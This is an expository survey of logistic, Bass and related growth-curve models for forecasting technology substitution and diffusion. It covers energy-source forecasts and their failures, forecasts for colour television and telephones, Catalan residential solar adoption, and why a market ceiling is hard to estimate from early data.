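Fisher and Pry assumed that many new technologies are simply better ways of meeting an existing need, and that a newcomer with a few percent of the market will go on to take all of it. They also assumed that the relative growth rate of its share, f, is proportional to the share that the old technology still holds:

(1/f) df/dt = r(1 − f)

This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1, or 100%. That leaves only two numbers to estimate, the rate r and the date when the newcomer reaches half the market. Fisher and Pry called the time the newcomer takes to go from 10% to 90% of the market, 4.4/r, the "takeover time".

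Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, points out that many unknown outside influences can affect total production, while market shares change much more regularly. A boom or a recession tends to affect both technologies alike, so it largely cancels out of the ratio between them. If sales of the new product grow at 12% a year and sales of the old one at 2%, the ratio of new sales to old, f/(1 − f), grows at 10% a year, and the new product's share, f, follows a logistic curve with r = 0.10. Sales of both products grow exponentially rather than logistically, and the old product sells more every year while its share shrinks towards zero.

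Fisher and Pry fitted the model to seventeen substitutions, which Peterka lists. The takeover time was 10.5 years for the basic oxygen furnace replacing the open-hearth furnace in steelmaking, 19 years for organic insecticides replacing inorganic ones, and 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber. When Fisher and Pry rescaled time in each record by its takeover time, all seventeen records lay close to a single curve. Synthetic rubber deviated most, because of the huge effort to produce it during the Second World War.

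These fits are weaker evidence for the assumption that substitutions run to completion. When the paper appeared, at least five of the seventeen had barely reached the halfway point or had not reached it. One was the replacement of metal by plastic in cars, with a midpoint in 1981 and a takeover time of sixteen years. On that schedule plastic would have had 90% of the market by 1989, but most cars still have metal bodies. The sample also includes only technologies that had already had some success. Grubler remarks that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of non-starters.

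### Horses and cars

The replacement of horses by cars in the United States is probably the most famous substitution. Nakicenovic (1986), in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*, analysed it as part of a wider study of transport. Grubler gives the takeover time as only twelve years, so r is about 0.37 a year. Mercure (2013), in *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, reproduces the data and shows the two shares crossing around 1915. These figures imply that cars made up about 10% of the combined total in 1909 and 90% in 1921. Grubler suggests the change was this fast because horses and cars both have working lives of ten to twelve years, so owners could complete it in about that time by buying a car whenever a horse needed replacing.

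The combined number of horses and cars grew throughout the substitution, which ended in the 1930s. It kept growing afterward because cars drew passengers away from trains and let people live in distant suburbs. By the mid-1990s Americans had registered about 150 million cars. The logistic curve could have helped an oat grower in 1915 decide when to plant something else, but it could not have been used to decide how large a car factory to build.

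Shares also depend on which competitors the analyst counts. According to Mercure, Frank Geels, who studies technological transitions, objected that Nakicenovic left out electric trams and bicycles. Both influenced the spread of the car without dominating the market, and such small competitors are easy to overlook in a chart of shares.

### Rules for several competitors

More than two large energy sources have competed worldwide for most of the past century. Coal's share of energy use rose as it replaced wood, then fell as oil and gas replaced coal. A single logistic curve cannot describe both the rise and the fall. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, worked out rules for this case at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. They treated each energy source as a technology that passes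 through growth, saturation and decline.

A growing source follows its own logistic curve, which the analyst fits to its past shares with the logit transform. A declining source also follows a logistic curve, but with a negative r, and newcomers do not affect it. Only one source can be saturating at any time, and it is the oldest one whose share is still growing. Its share is whatever the others leave:

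f = 1 − (sum of all other shares)

This remainder first grows more slowly than a logistic curve, then peaks and falls. Let y be the logit of the remainder, with slope y′ and curvature y″. Under the last rule, saturation ends when y″/y′ reaches its minimum after the peak. The source then declines logistically, keeping the slope it has at that moment, and the next-oldest source takes over the remainder.

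Suppose an old source starts with 40% of the market and declines with r = −0.03 a year, a new source starts with 2% and grows with r = 0.06 a year, and a middle source has the remaining 58%. After forty years, the old source's logit has fallen from −0.41 to −1.61, a share of 17%. The new source's logit has risen from −3.89 to −1.49, a share of 18%, which leaves 65% for the middle source. The table gives all three shares in percent.

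| Year | Old source | Middle source | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 58 | 2 |
| 20 | 27 | 67 | 6 |
| 40 | 17 | 65 | 18 |
| 60 | 10 | 47 | 43 |
| 80 | 6 | 23 | 71 |
| 100 | 3 | 8 | 89 |
| 120 | 2 | 2 | 96 |

The middle source peaks at 68% around year 28, when the new source begins to gain more each year than the old one loses. The ratio y″/y′ reaches its minimum around year 88, when the middle source is at 15%. From then on, the middle source declines with r = −0.064 and the new source supplies the remainder. Without this switch, the shares of the old and new sources would add up to more than 100% after year 143, making the middle source's share negative.

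Marchetti and Nakicenovic chose the test for the end of saturation because it worked in the cases they had examined, not because a theory of energy markets implied it. Some of their results also follow from the model's rules, even though they look like discoveries. For example, they assumed at the outset that newcomers do not affect declining fuels. When they then tried a faster growth rate for nuclear power, it took share mainly from natural gas and had no effect on fuels already in decline, which they found "very refreshing, if unexpected".

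### A century of regular change

Marchetti and Nakicenovic applied the method to about 300 cases, from the whole world to the electricity industries of single countries. For the world they used annual figures for 1860–1974, and the fitted lines closely followed the shares of wood, coal, oil and gas. A new source took about a hundred years to climb from 1% to 50%, so r was about 0.046 a year. Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades* reports that coal rose from 5% of the world's fuel energy around 1840 to about half by 1900, which implies a similar r of 0.049.

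Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that the energy system behaved as though it had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". Wars and depressions changed each source's share of world energy only temporarily.

They also ran a backtest, using only the figures for 1900–1920 to extend the curves to the 1970s. Natural gas ended up about 7 percentage points off, while the other sources stayed closer to their curves. This is a remarkable result for half a century that included a depression and a world war, but it is not quite a forecast, because they had seen the whole record before they settled on the rules.

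### The forecasts and the outcome

Marchetti and Nakicenovic knew that their projections contradicted most others. They expected coal to disappear fairly rapidly, gas to become the leading fuel for the next fifty years, and solar, geothermal and fusion to remain negligible over the same period. Nuclear power had too short a record for them to estimate its slope, so they assumed a share of 6% in 2000, tried 10% as an alternative, and called this the weakest point of their predictions. They also wondered what cars in West Germany would run on, since their curves implied that oil would virtually disappear there as a primary energy source by 2000, but oil was still Germany's largest energy source that year.

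In *Energy scenarios*, Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2007) compared Marchetti's original 1977 world forecast with what happened. The table adds the nuclear assumption from the 1979 report and the shares for 2023. All figures are percentages of the world's primary energy, which is energy counted before it is converted into electricity or other forms.

| | Forecast for 2000 | Actual, about 2000 | Actual, 2023 |
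|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25 | 37 | 32 |
| Natural gas | 52 | 25 | 23 |
| Coal | 10 | 25 | 26 |
| Nuclear power | 6 | 6–7 | 4 |

Marchetti and Nakicenovic left hydropower out of their world figures. Leaving it out of the actual figures for 2000 too would raise each share by at most three points, which is small compared with the 27-point error for gas. Assuming no change from the mid-1970s, when oil had very roughly 46% of the market, coal 27% and gas 18%, would have given a more accurate forecast for all three fuels than the model did.

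Nuclear power reached the cautious 6%, but its share then shrank. If it had kept growing as fast as coal, oil and gas once did, it would have passed 15% by 2023. The decline also counts against Fisher and Pry's view that a technology that has gained a few percent of the market will go on to take it over completely.

The model's supporters were slow to accept that it had failed. In 1986 Nakicenovic noted that the shares of coal and gas in the United States had been off the model's trend lines for a decade, but pointed out that earlier departures had lasted more than twenty years before the shares returned to trend. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, reports that work from IIASA used the model unchanged as late as 2002. In his updated version of Marchetti's chart, the departures begin in the mid-1960s and grow over time.

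### Why coal held its share

Marchetti and Nakicenovic argued that neither scarcity nor politics drove the shift from one energy source to another. Coal had spread while wood was still plentiful, oil had spread while coal was still plentiful, and a century of political upheaval had barely disturbed the trends. They also doubted that the oil price rises of 1973 were enough to change the rates of substitution.

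Governments and energy buyers changed course after 1973. In the United States, a 1978 law favoured coal by restricting the use of oil and natural gas in new power stations. Congress repealed the main restrictions in 1987. Nuclear power suffered from the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and from its cost. In France, which built more reactors than any other European country, each new generation of reactors cost more than the last. Kleidon, Lesch and Conser (2025), in *Electricity in international comparison*, attribute this partly to stricter safety requirements.

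The energy scholar Vaclav Smil, one of the first to criticize Marchetti's conclusions, argued that because of these and other forces, energy sources had stopped replacing one another and their shares had become largely stable. Devezas and colleagues summarize his list, which also includes the collapse of the Soviet Union and the worldwide revival of coal. The Center for Jobs profile *Meet Vaclav Smil* emphasizes China's economic boom and growing demand for coal.

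China's growth shows a weakness in treating the world as one market. Fossil fuels, mainly coal, overtook wood in France in 1875, but in China only in 1965 and in India in the late 1970s. Each fuel's world share is an average over countries at very different stages of this transition, so it can change even when no country changes its mix of fuels. Suppose one region gets 20% of its energy from coal and another gets 70%. If the second region's share of world energy use rises from 10% to 30%, coal's share of the total rises from 25% to 35%.

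The historians Gross and Needham (2026) raise a broader objection in *Toward a New Energy History*. They argue that smooth curves hide the long political and economic struggles to build a new energy system, and that new energy sources almost never wholly replace old ones. Coal's share of world energy is now about half what it was in 1900, yet the world burns several times as much of it. Horses did disappear from American roads, but a falling share need not mean falling use, and carbon emissions depend on how much coal people burn.

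### Defences of the method

Modis accepts that Marchetti's picture is "unquestionably no longer valid" but still regards the logistic as a natural law. In his view, growth follows the curve to completion under natural conditions, but wars, ill-conceived government decisions and major technological breakthroughs can make it deviate. He counts an event as natural if events of the same kind occurred during the years used to fit the curve.

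By that standard, the defence does not work for the 1970s forecasts. Their data covered two world wars, a depression and many changes of government, so an oil embargo and some energy laws were hardly a new kind of disturbance. Like Pearl's proviso about changed conditions, the defence can excuse any failed forecast.

A more modest defence is that some substitutions stop early. Modis recalls that Fisher and Pry warned of "locked" market segments, which a newcomer cannot enter. *Long-term diffusion factors of technological development* (Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka, 1996) attributes to Blackman a later version of their model that allows for this by giving the new technology a ceiling below 100%. That is sensible, but the forecaster must then guess the ceiling, as Griliches did.

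Devezas and colleagues proposed that the model had left out a competitor, energy efficiency. Better windows and engines reduce the need for fuel, so the team gave efficiency its own market share. If the world produces 1.5 times as much per unit of energy as in the starting year, a fuel with 45% of the market counts as 30%, and the other 15 percentage points go to efficiency. The researchers also combined oil and gas into one source. With these changes, the long pattern of substitution seemed to continue.

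Efficiency did improve, by about 45% worldwide between 1970 and 2000. But this adjustment divides every fossil fuel's share by the same number, so it cannot explain why coal did so much better against gas than Marchetti forecast. Dividing by 1.45 lowers coal's share from 25% to 17%, closer to the forecast of 10%, but it also lowers gas to 17%, further from the forecast of 52%. Combining oil and gas hides the error in the gas forecast.

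Modis tried other groupings and chose those that gave straight lines. An earlier version of his work, *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024), used data up to 2017, combined coal with oil, and gas with hydropower, and forecast that other renewables would supply 5.4% of the world's energy in 2050. The later version used data up to 2020, treated gas and hydropower separately, and forecast 28%. The midpoint of his logistic curve for total energy use also moved, from 1997 (±3 years with 90% confidence) in the earlier version to 2005 in the later one. Part of the difference comes from a revision of the underlying statistics, but the stated margin of error did not account for that revision or for the choice of groups.

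### Replacing the saturation rule

Other researchers have tried to derive substitution from the reasons people choose one technology over another. Peterka had already done so at IIASA in 1977, by assuming that an established technology must pay for its own growth. If every technology needs the same investment, s, to add one unit of output, then

(1/f) df/dt = (average cost − own cost)/s

Here the average is over all competitors, weighted by their shares. A source gains share when it costs less than average and loses share when it costs more. With two competitors and constant costs, this reduces to the Fisher–Pry model, with r equal to the cost difference divided by s.

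Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka used a similar equation, borrowed from the study of evolution. They multiplied each technology's share by its competitiveness and divided by the market average to get its share in the next step. Suppose the three sources in the earlier example have competitiveness 0.97, 1 and 1.05. The average starts at 0.989, so the middle source's share rises from 58% to 58.6% in one step. As the new source spreads, the average passes 1 and the middle source starts to decline. The equation produces this peak without a special rule. It also lets a stronger newcomer speed the decline of the oldest source, which the 1979 rules did not allow.

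Technologies can also help one another. *The hybrid dilemma* (2025) uses the equations for interacting species, with separate terms for a technology's own growth and for the effect of its rivals. These equations can represent hybrid cars as either a lasting alternative to electric cars or a step towards them.

These equations explain more than the rules of 1979 but do not necessarily forecast better. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka estimated competitiveness from past shares and acknowledged that it stays roughly constant only over fairly short periods. A change such as the revival of coal would therefore still have surprised someone using their model in 1975.

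Mercure tried to avoid fitting past shares because a new technology has too short a record for a reliable fit. He instead derived the rates of substitution from how long machines last, how fast their makers can expand production, and how investors with different needs choose between them. By 2014, simulations using this theory covered 54 countries and 24 technologies. Users can change a tax or a subsidy and calculate how the shares respond, whereas Marchetti and Nakicenovic had treated politics as a disturbance that would soon pass.

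## Consumer goods and telephones: contests between growth curves

The short-record problem is worst for a company launching a new product, because before the launch there are no sales to fit. Marketing researchers therefore began with how people come to buy something for the first time. The best-known model of this kind comes from Bass (1969), *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, which tested it on past sales of eleven consumer durables, goods that people keep for years. The model predicted the size and timing of the sales peaks well.

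### The Bass model

Bass supposed that people buy a new product for one of two reasons. Some respond to advertising or news, whatever other people are doing, and some copy those who already own it. If K people will eventually buy the product and Y have bought it so far, then

dY/dt = (p + qY/K)(K − Y)

Here K − Y is the number of people who have yet to buy, and p + qY/K is the rate at which each of them buys. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of this rate that does not depend on other buyers. The coefficient of imitation, q, is multiplied by the share of eventual buyers who already own the product. When p = 0, the equation becomes dY/dt = qY(1 − Y/K), which is the logistic with r = q. When q = 0, there is no S-curve, and sales are highest at launch.

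A logistic curve can never start from zero, since nobody would be there to copy. A Bass curve can, because advertising alone brings in pK buyers a year at the start. Otherwise the two curves are very closely related. Let Z stand for Y + pK/q. Substituting it into the equation gives

dZ/dt = (p + q)Z[1 − Z/(K + pK/q)]

This is a logistic equation with a ceiling of K(1 + p/q) and an initial growth rate of p + q. A Bass curve is therefore a logistic curve moved down by pK/q and cut off where it crosses zero.

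Van Brempt (2019), in *Forecasting modellen voor nieuwe producten*, gives an example with K = 100, p = 0.005 and q = 0.2. If time is in years, this is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 102.5 and r = 0.205, shifted down by 2.5. The shifted curve reaches 4 after five years, 14 after ten and 92 after thirty. Its inflection point comes after ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 18 years, at K(1 − p/q)/2 = 48.75, very close to the 50 of an ordinary logistic with the same K. Over the whole curve, purchases that come from p make up a share of (p/q) ln(1 + q/p), or 9% of all buyers. When p is this small, a forecaster can hardly tell the curve from an ordinary logistic except near the launch.

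Multiplying out the brackets shows how to estimate the constants:

dY/dt = pK + (q − p)Y − (q/K)Y²

Yearly sales form a parabola when plotted against Y, the number of buyers so far, so ordinary regression can estimate the three coefficients. The parabola falls back to zero when Y reaches K. Early sales cover only the rising side, so an estimate of K made from them depends on a part of the parabola that nobody has observed.

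Forecasters with few or no sales figures can use estimates of p and q from older products. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) collected 213 sets of estimates from fifteen articles and showed how to combine them with new data. The averages were about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. At those values, sales peak after six years, and p accounts for about a fifth of all buyers. The size of the market, K, is harder to estimate this way because it is specific to each product.

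### The forecast for colour television

Bass also used the model to forecast that American sales of colour television sets, then growing very fast, would peak in 1968 at a little under 7 million a year. Others in the business expected a longer boom. In *The Color Television Industry*, Ward (1966) estimated production at 4.5 to 4.7 million sets for 1966, about 80% more than in 1965, and projected sales of 6.5 to 7 million for 1967, with further increases possible as sets became smaller and cheaper. According to Time's *Color TV*, manufacturers had counted on more than 7 million in 1967 but cut their estimates by a million during the year.

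Sales came to about 5.6 million in 1967 and 6.2 million in each of the next two years, then fell to 5.3 million in 1970. Up to then Bass's forecast was very good, and a manufacturer who believed it would have avoided building too many factories. But sales recovered to more than 7 million in 1971 and reached about 10 million in 1973, so the 1968 peak did not last. Some of the later sets were replacements or second sets, and the model covers only first purchases, so we can't tell from total sales whether first purchases peaked when Bass expected.

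The model also leaves out price, which Time considered the main cause of the 1967 slump. Philco-Ford, which offered a set for $299, sold 65% more in the first half of that year than in the same period of 1966. In *Color Television Market Penetration Dynamics*, LaPadula included cost in a model of the same market, tested it on figures for 1954–1971, and forecast the market to 1980 with a range of uncertainty.

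In 1994 Bass and two colleagues added price and advertising to the original model by multiplying the growth rate by a factor x(t), which depends on the percentage changes in both. If price and advertising change by steady percentages, x(t) is constant and the curve keeps its shape. This explains why the original model often fits well without including prices. The extended model is less useful for forecasting, because the forecaster must first predict next year's prices. Researchers have since added successive product generations, random disturbances and other features, and *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) surveys the results.

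### Seventeen curves and 25 telephone records

By the 1990s forecasters had dozens of S-curves to choose from and little evidence about which to use. Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam tested seventeen of them in *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), using 25 records of telephone penetration (telephones relative to population) from fifteen countries. They fitted each curve to twenty years of a record and compared its forecasts with the data for the next ten or eleven years.

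They measured accuracy with the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, and the mean absolute percentage error, which expresses each miss as a percentage of the actual figure. They also noted whether the fitting procedure converged, whether each constant was statistically significant and whether the estimated ceiling was plausible.

Three simple curves did best: the ordinary logistic, the Gompertz and a "local" logistic. The local version starts each forecast from the latest observation instead of from the fitted curve, so any gap between the two carries over into the forecast. For example, with a ceiling of 100 and r of 0.2 a year, the fitted curve might stand at 50 when the latest count is only 45. The ordinary logistic would then forecast 73 in five years' time, and the local logistic would forecast 69.

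These three significantly outperformed more elaborate curves, including the flexible logistic (FLOG), which has an extra constant that lets the inflection point move. They also outperformed the "extended logistic", which MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, identifies as another name for the Bass curve. That is understandable for telephones, because the Bass curve's constant p matters mainly at the start, and telephones had been spreading for decades before most such records began. Those records therefore give little information about p.

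The contest covered only one kind of technology and ended before mobile phones began to displace fixed lines. The 25 telephone records are also not fully independent tests, since a recession or a new type of exchange could affect many countries at once. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) has since made a broader comparison, using 120 technologies.

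### Why the best fit often forecasts badly

The Bertalanffy–Richards curve becomes a logistic when β = 1, so with β free it can always fit past data at least as closely as the logistic does. But the fitted β may partly reflect errors in the data, and small changes in β can have large effects on the curve's later values.

The curves fitted to Pearl and Reed's three census counts gave forecasts for 1920 within 5 million of one another, but their ceilings ranged from 197 million to almost 11 billion. If a forecaster used a fourth count to choose β, an error of a few percent in that count could move the ceiling by hundreds of millions.

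When several curves fit the data about equally well, the one with the smallest error may have fit best by chance, and its forecast will not be more accurate for that reason. Pearl's refitted curve of 1940 had already shown that a closer fit to sixteen censuses could give a worse forecast of the seventeenth.

In their 1998 paper *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam studied how to choose among growth models. They gathered 29 models and sorted them by the timing of the inflection point into three classes, which Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) call symmetric, asymmetric and flexible in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*. Meade and Islam considered stability as well as fit. A model is unstable if its constants change a great deal when the forecaster adds another observation. They tested their approach on simulated data, for which they knew the true curve.

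It was easier to identify the right class than the best model within it. They therefore combined the forecasts of several models, and the combinations tended to beat their individual members. Simple algebra explains part of the gain. If two forecasts miss by e₁ and e₂, their average misses by (e₁ + e₂)/2, and

[(e₁ + e₂)/2]² = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − [(e₁ − e₂)/2]²

The squared error of the average of two forecasts is never larger than the mean of their squared errors, and it is much smaller when one forecast is too high and the other too low. For the American population in 2020, the logistic curve fitted to the three counts was 141 million too low and the Gompertz curve was 211 million too high. Their average, 366 million, was only 35 million too high.

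An average can still be less accurate than the better of the two forecasts. For 1940, the logistic forecast was 5 million too high and the Gompertz forecast 31 million too high, so their average was 18 million too high. Averaging is a sensible precaution when, as in 1910, nobody has good grounds for choosing between the curves, but it doesn't protect against a fault that all the curves share, such as assuming a fixed ceiling when the real one is rising.

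### The flexible curve and the straight line

Marinakis (2012), in *Forecasting technology diffusion with the Richards model*, preferred one flexible curve for everything. A modified Richards curve, closely related to the Bertalanffy–Richards family, fitted a variety of records for which other researchers would have used the Bass, Gompertz or logistic curve. A few widely spaced points were enough for forecasting if they extended to the final bend towards the ceiling, as were closely spaced points that covered only the early upward bend.

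The second result is weak evidence for early forecasting because Marinakis calculated the test data from the Richards model itself. Fitting the right equation to a small piece of an exact curve can recover the curve's constants. Real records contain errors and may follow some other curve, so this test was much easier than forecasting telephones. It did not show that the Richards curve forecasts better than simpler curves.

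MacRae tested growth curves on real records of decline for 25 technologies that newer ones were replacing. The Bass and logistic curves consistently did better than the Gompertz and the log-logistic, which uses the logarithm of time instead of time. But over short horizons, a straight line through the last three observations matched or beat all of these curves. A straight line had also done almost as well as Pearl and Reed's logistic for the censuses of 1920 to 1940.

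Two other methods in the same study did not require fitting a curve to each technology. One rescaled the 25 records, averaged them and used the result as a standard path of decline. It was about as accurate as the two best curves. The other pooled forecasts for twelve of the records from an online panel of 250 British managers with forecasting experience. The pooled forecasts were better than any of the curves when the managers saw the data as a table, but not when they saw it as a graph.

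The Gompertz was among the better curves for growing telephone networks but among the worse ones for declining technologies, so these results do not give a consistent ranking. MacRae cites Young's 1993 comparison of growth curves, among other studies, as evidence that results vary from case to case and that no model is generally accepted. Meade and Islam's 2006 review, *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation*, found that the main models existed by 1970 and that later work mostly made them more flexible. Tsai and colleagues examined 25 studies that extrapolated trends, selected from 5,498 articles, and also found no generally accepted best method. They thought that newer models combining curves with machine learning needed more evidence.

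### Counting how much people use

All these contests depended on the assumption that the right curve is S-shaped. This is most plausible when the data are counts of people who have adopted something, because nobody can adopt it twice and the number of people is limited. Many records instead measure the amount of use, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity or tonnes of rail freight.

In 2006 the economists Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Emilie Rovito presented a database covering more than 100 technologies in over 150 countries across two centuries. They distinguished the extensive margin, the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, from the intensive margin, how much each of them uses it. When they included the intensive margin, they found that technologies did not generally spread along logistic curves.

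Suppose, for example, that the share of households with a telephone follows the logistic curve from the start of this report, with r = 0.3 and a ceiling of 100%, while calls per household increase by 3% a year. After thirty years, 98.8% of households have a telephone, but each household makes 2.4 times as many calls as at the start, and the total number of calls keeps growing by about 3% a year. Fitting a logistic curve to that total would give a ceiling that does not exist.

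Comin and Hobijn's evidence therefore limits the conclusions that the success of Griliches and Bass can support, but it does not refute either of them, since Griliches measured the share of corn acreage under hybrids and Bass counted first purchases. Mobile subscriptions, for instance, seem to count adopters, but many people have more than one, so the total can exceed the population. Van Brempt fitted the Bass, logistic and Gompertz curves to subscriptions in five European countries. The curves fitted well where growth was smooth, but none could match the fluctuations in the less regular records, and growth differed considerably even between these fairly similar countries.

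The speed of adoption and the intensity of use can also change differently across the world. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) studied 31 technologies in 139 countries. The delay before adoption fell from 50 years for technologies introduced before 1950 to 15 years for those introduced after 2000. Yet developing economies still used technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced ones. A forecaster who used a rich country's ceiling for a poor one could therefore be badly wrong even if the technology arrived on time.

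### Phones that replace other phones

If growth is logistic, it should also be nearly exponential at the start. Jin, Song and colleagues tested this in *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2019), using four large sets of records. One set, from a northern European telephone company, recorded the handset changes of 3.6 million people between 2006 and 2014. The others covered car sales in North America, daily downloads of iPhone apps and the number of scientists publishing in different fields.

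They compared exponential and logistic growth with a power law, in which the total after time t is

I(t) = I(1)t^η

The exponent η differs from product to product. Under a power law the relative growth rate is η/t, so it falls as the product ages. With η = 1.5, the total grows by a factor of 2.8 between day 10 and day 20, but by only 15% between day 100 and day 110. Exponential growth would multiply the total by the same factor in both periods.

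Jin and colleagues chose between the curves using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra constants. The last column of the table applies a stricter standard and gives the share of cases in which a power law explained more than 99% of the variation.

| | Number of cases | Power law preferred (%) | Very close power-law fit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handset models | 885 | 98.6 | 27.1 |
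| Car models | 126 | 83.5 | 29.4 |
| Apps | 2,672 | 79.6 | 38.3 |
| Scientific fields | 6,399 | 74.1 | 27.2 |

They tested their method for bias against exponential growth on 168 influenza outbreaks in the United States, where they expected exponential growth, and it correctly selected the exponential. The power law fit clearly better than the other curves in most of the four sets, but the last column shows that it was often only the best of several imperfect descriptions.

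The handset records also suggested a cause. People were more likely to switch to a phone that already had many users, and some pairs of phones were much more natural replacements than others. The rate of switching to a phone also fell in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time since its release. New models reached the market at a steady rate, so the number of newer rivals grew in proportion to a phone's age. If N is the number of people using it, these effects give

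(1/N) dN/dt = η/t − 1/τ

where τ measures how long the phone lasts before newer ones displace it. The solution is N = ht^η e^(−t/τ), with h a constant for the initial excitement. The number of users first grows as a power law, peaks at t = ητ and then declines. In a logistic model the brake comes from running out of potential buyers, but here it comes from competitors, and it operates from the first day.

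A Bass curve would not start the same way either. Soon after launch, it is approximately Y = pKt, a power law with an exponent of 1, whereas most of the exponents in the four sets were not whole numbers.

This is strong evidence against using a logistic curve for a single phone or car model, but much weaker evidence against using one for mobile phones or cars as a whole. A category's total combines many models, whose users include both people switching from earlier models and first-time owners, so it can follow an S-curve even if no single model does.

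### Solar panels on Catalan homes

For some products the additional constant in the Bass model makes no difference. Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet (2026), in *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, studied solar panels that households in Catalonia installed for their own use. The official register does not record which installations are residential, so they counted those below 10 kilowatts, a total of 102,858 by the end of May 2024.

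They fitted both curves to the data from June 2016 onward. Both fits gave estimates of 118,600 installations for K, 1.46 a year for q and late January 2023 for the inflection date. The estimate of p in the Bass model was zero to four decimal places, with a standard error of 0.0019. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each constant and is better when lower. The logistic scored 816.9 and the Bass model 821.5.

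The two curves fitted equally well, and the logistic scored better only because it has one fewer constant. The penalty for an extra constant is the logarithm of the number of observations, which is about 4.6 for 96 monthly totals and accounts for that entire difference.

Callau-Boix and colleagues concluded that households had mainly imitated one another. The result is consistent with imitation, but the choice of period favoured that conclusion. Although the register goes back to 2002, the fit left out the early years, when the first owners had few neighbours to copy and p would have mattered most. S-curves can also arise because people differ in how willing they are to buy. The researchers tested for several such alternatives and found no clear sign of them, which is useful but indirect evidence of imitation.

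Their conclusion that installations were close to saturation needs more caution. They derived the ceiling from residential data but compared it with a total of 112,086 installations, which included larger systems on farms, businesses and public buildings. The ceiling is only 6% above that total, but about 15% above the residential count.

Even that ceiling may not last. It is a small fraction of the homes in a region of about 8 million people, although many of those homes are flats without a roof of their own. Callau-Boix and colleagues also estimated a factor like Bass's x(t) from the data. They found that public attention, measured by Google searches about electricity prices and a "solar tax", affected installations more than regulation or economic conditions did when considered separately. Electricity prices in Spain soared in 2021 and 2022 and then fell, so some of the slowdown in 2023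 may reflect fading interest rather than a shortage of suitable homes. Another price rise could start a new wave of installations.

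## A simulated technology: estimating the ceiling from early data

Nobody will know for years whether the estimated ceiling for Catalan solar panels is right. In a simulation, researchers choose the true ceiling, add noise to the data and check how closely a fitting method recovers that ceiling. Such tests show that the ceiling, K, is much harder to estimate than the growth rate. A forecaster who has seen only the first few percent of a logistic curve can be wrong about K by a factor of ten, even when the fitted curve matches the data very well.

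### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

Suppose a technology has r = 0.3 per year and has reached Y = 5. If its ceiling is 100, it grows by 0.3 × 0.95, or 28.5%, a year, and if its ceiling is 1,000, it grows by 0.3 × 0.995, or 29.85%. A tenfold difference in the ceiling therefore changes growth by only 1.35 percentage points. If each yearly count has a typical error of 10%, the growth between two counts has a typical error of about 14 points, about ten times the difference the forecaster is trying to detect.

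The forecaster doesn't know r either, and a curve with the wrong ceiling can still fit the early data if its r is slightly different. The table shows three logistic curves that start at 1 and reach 5 after five and a half years.

| Ceiling | r per year | Y after 2.75 years | After 5.5 years | After 15.5 years | After 25.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.335 | 2.34 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.300 | 2.25 | 5 | 51 | 96 |
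| 1,000 | 0.293 | 2.24 | 5 | 86 | 639 |

During the first five and a half years, the curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 differ by at most about 0.7%. Twenty years later, the curve with the higher ceiling is almost seven times as high as the other. A ceiling of 20 is a little easier to rule out, since its curve differs from the one with a ceiling of 100 by up to 4%. Early data can therefore be used to set a rough lower limit for K, but not to distinguish between sufficiently high ceilings.

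The logit transform shows why r is easier to estimate. When Y is much smaller than K,

ln[Y/(K − Y)] ≈ ln Y − ln K

A wrong estimate of the ceiling moves the whole line up or down but hardly changes its slope, r, so it mainly shifts the estimated date of the inflection point. If K̂ is the estimated ceiling and K the true one, that date is off by about ln(K̂/K)/r. With r = 0.3 per year, a ceiling estimate ten times too high puts the inflection point almost eight years too late.

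Mathematical biologists have reached the same conclusion. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) concludes that early observations can determine the logistic growth rate but not the ceiling. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), simulated data from the early and middle phases gave an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling. But when the unknowns were the growth rate and the starting size, data from those phases gave tighter estimates than the same number of observations spread over the whole curve. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) reports that even an experimenter who can alter the ceiling learns little by doing so early, because the ceiling has little effect on growth at that stage.

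Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, gave a standard least-squares program sixteen noisy observations from the part of a curve below 12% of its ceiling. The program failed to find a best fit, both with these data and with data up to the inflection point. With data up to 88% of the ceiling, its estimates of the ceiling, K, ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 times the true value, and with data up to 95%, from 0.90 to 1.18 times. Adding observations narrowed these ranges, but the fits that had failed still failed. The test was harsh because Cook's typical error was 5% of the ceiling, larger than the earliest true values. A reader replied with a Bayesian fit to 10,000 observations from the same early stretch. It put the growth rate r between 0.91 and 1.01, close to the true value of 1, but still could not determine the ceiling.

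### Two fitting methods

Regression on the logits automates what Griliches did by eye. A computer tries many ceilings and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared distances between the transformed points and a fitted straight line. The other common method, non-linear least squares, adjusts K, r and t₀ together to minimize the sum of squared distances between the curve and the untransformed observations.

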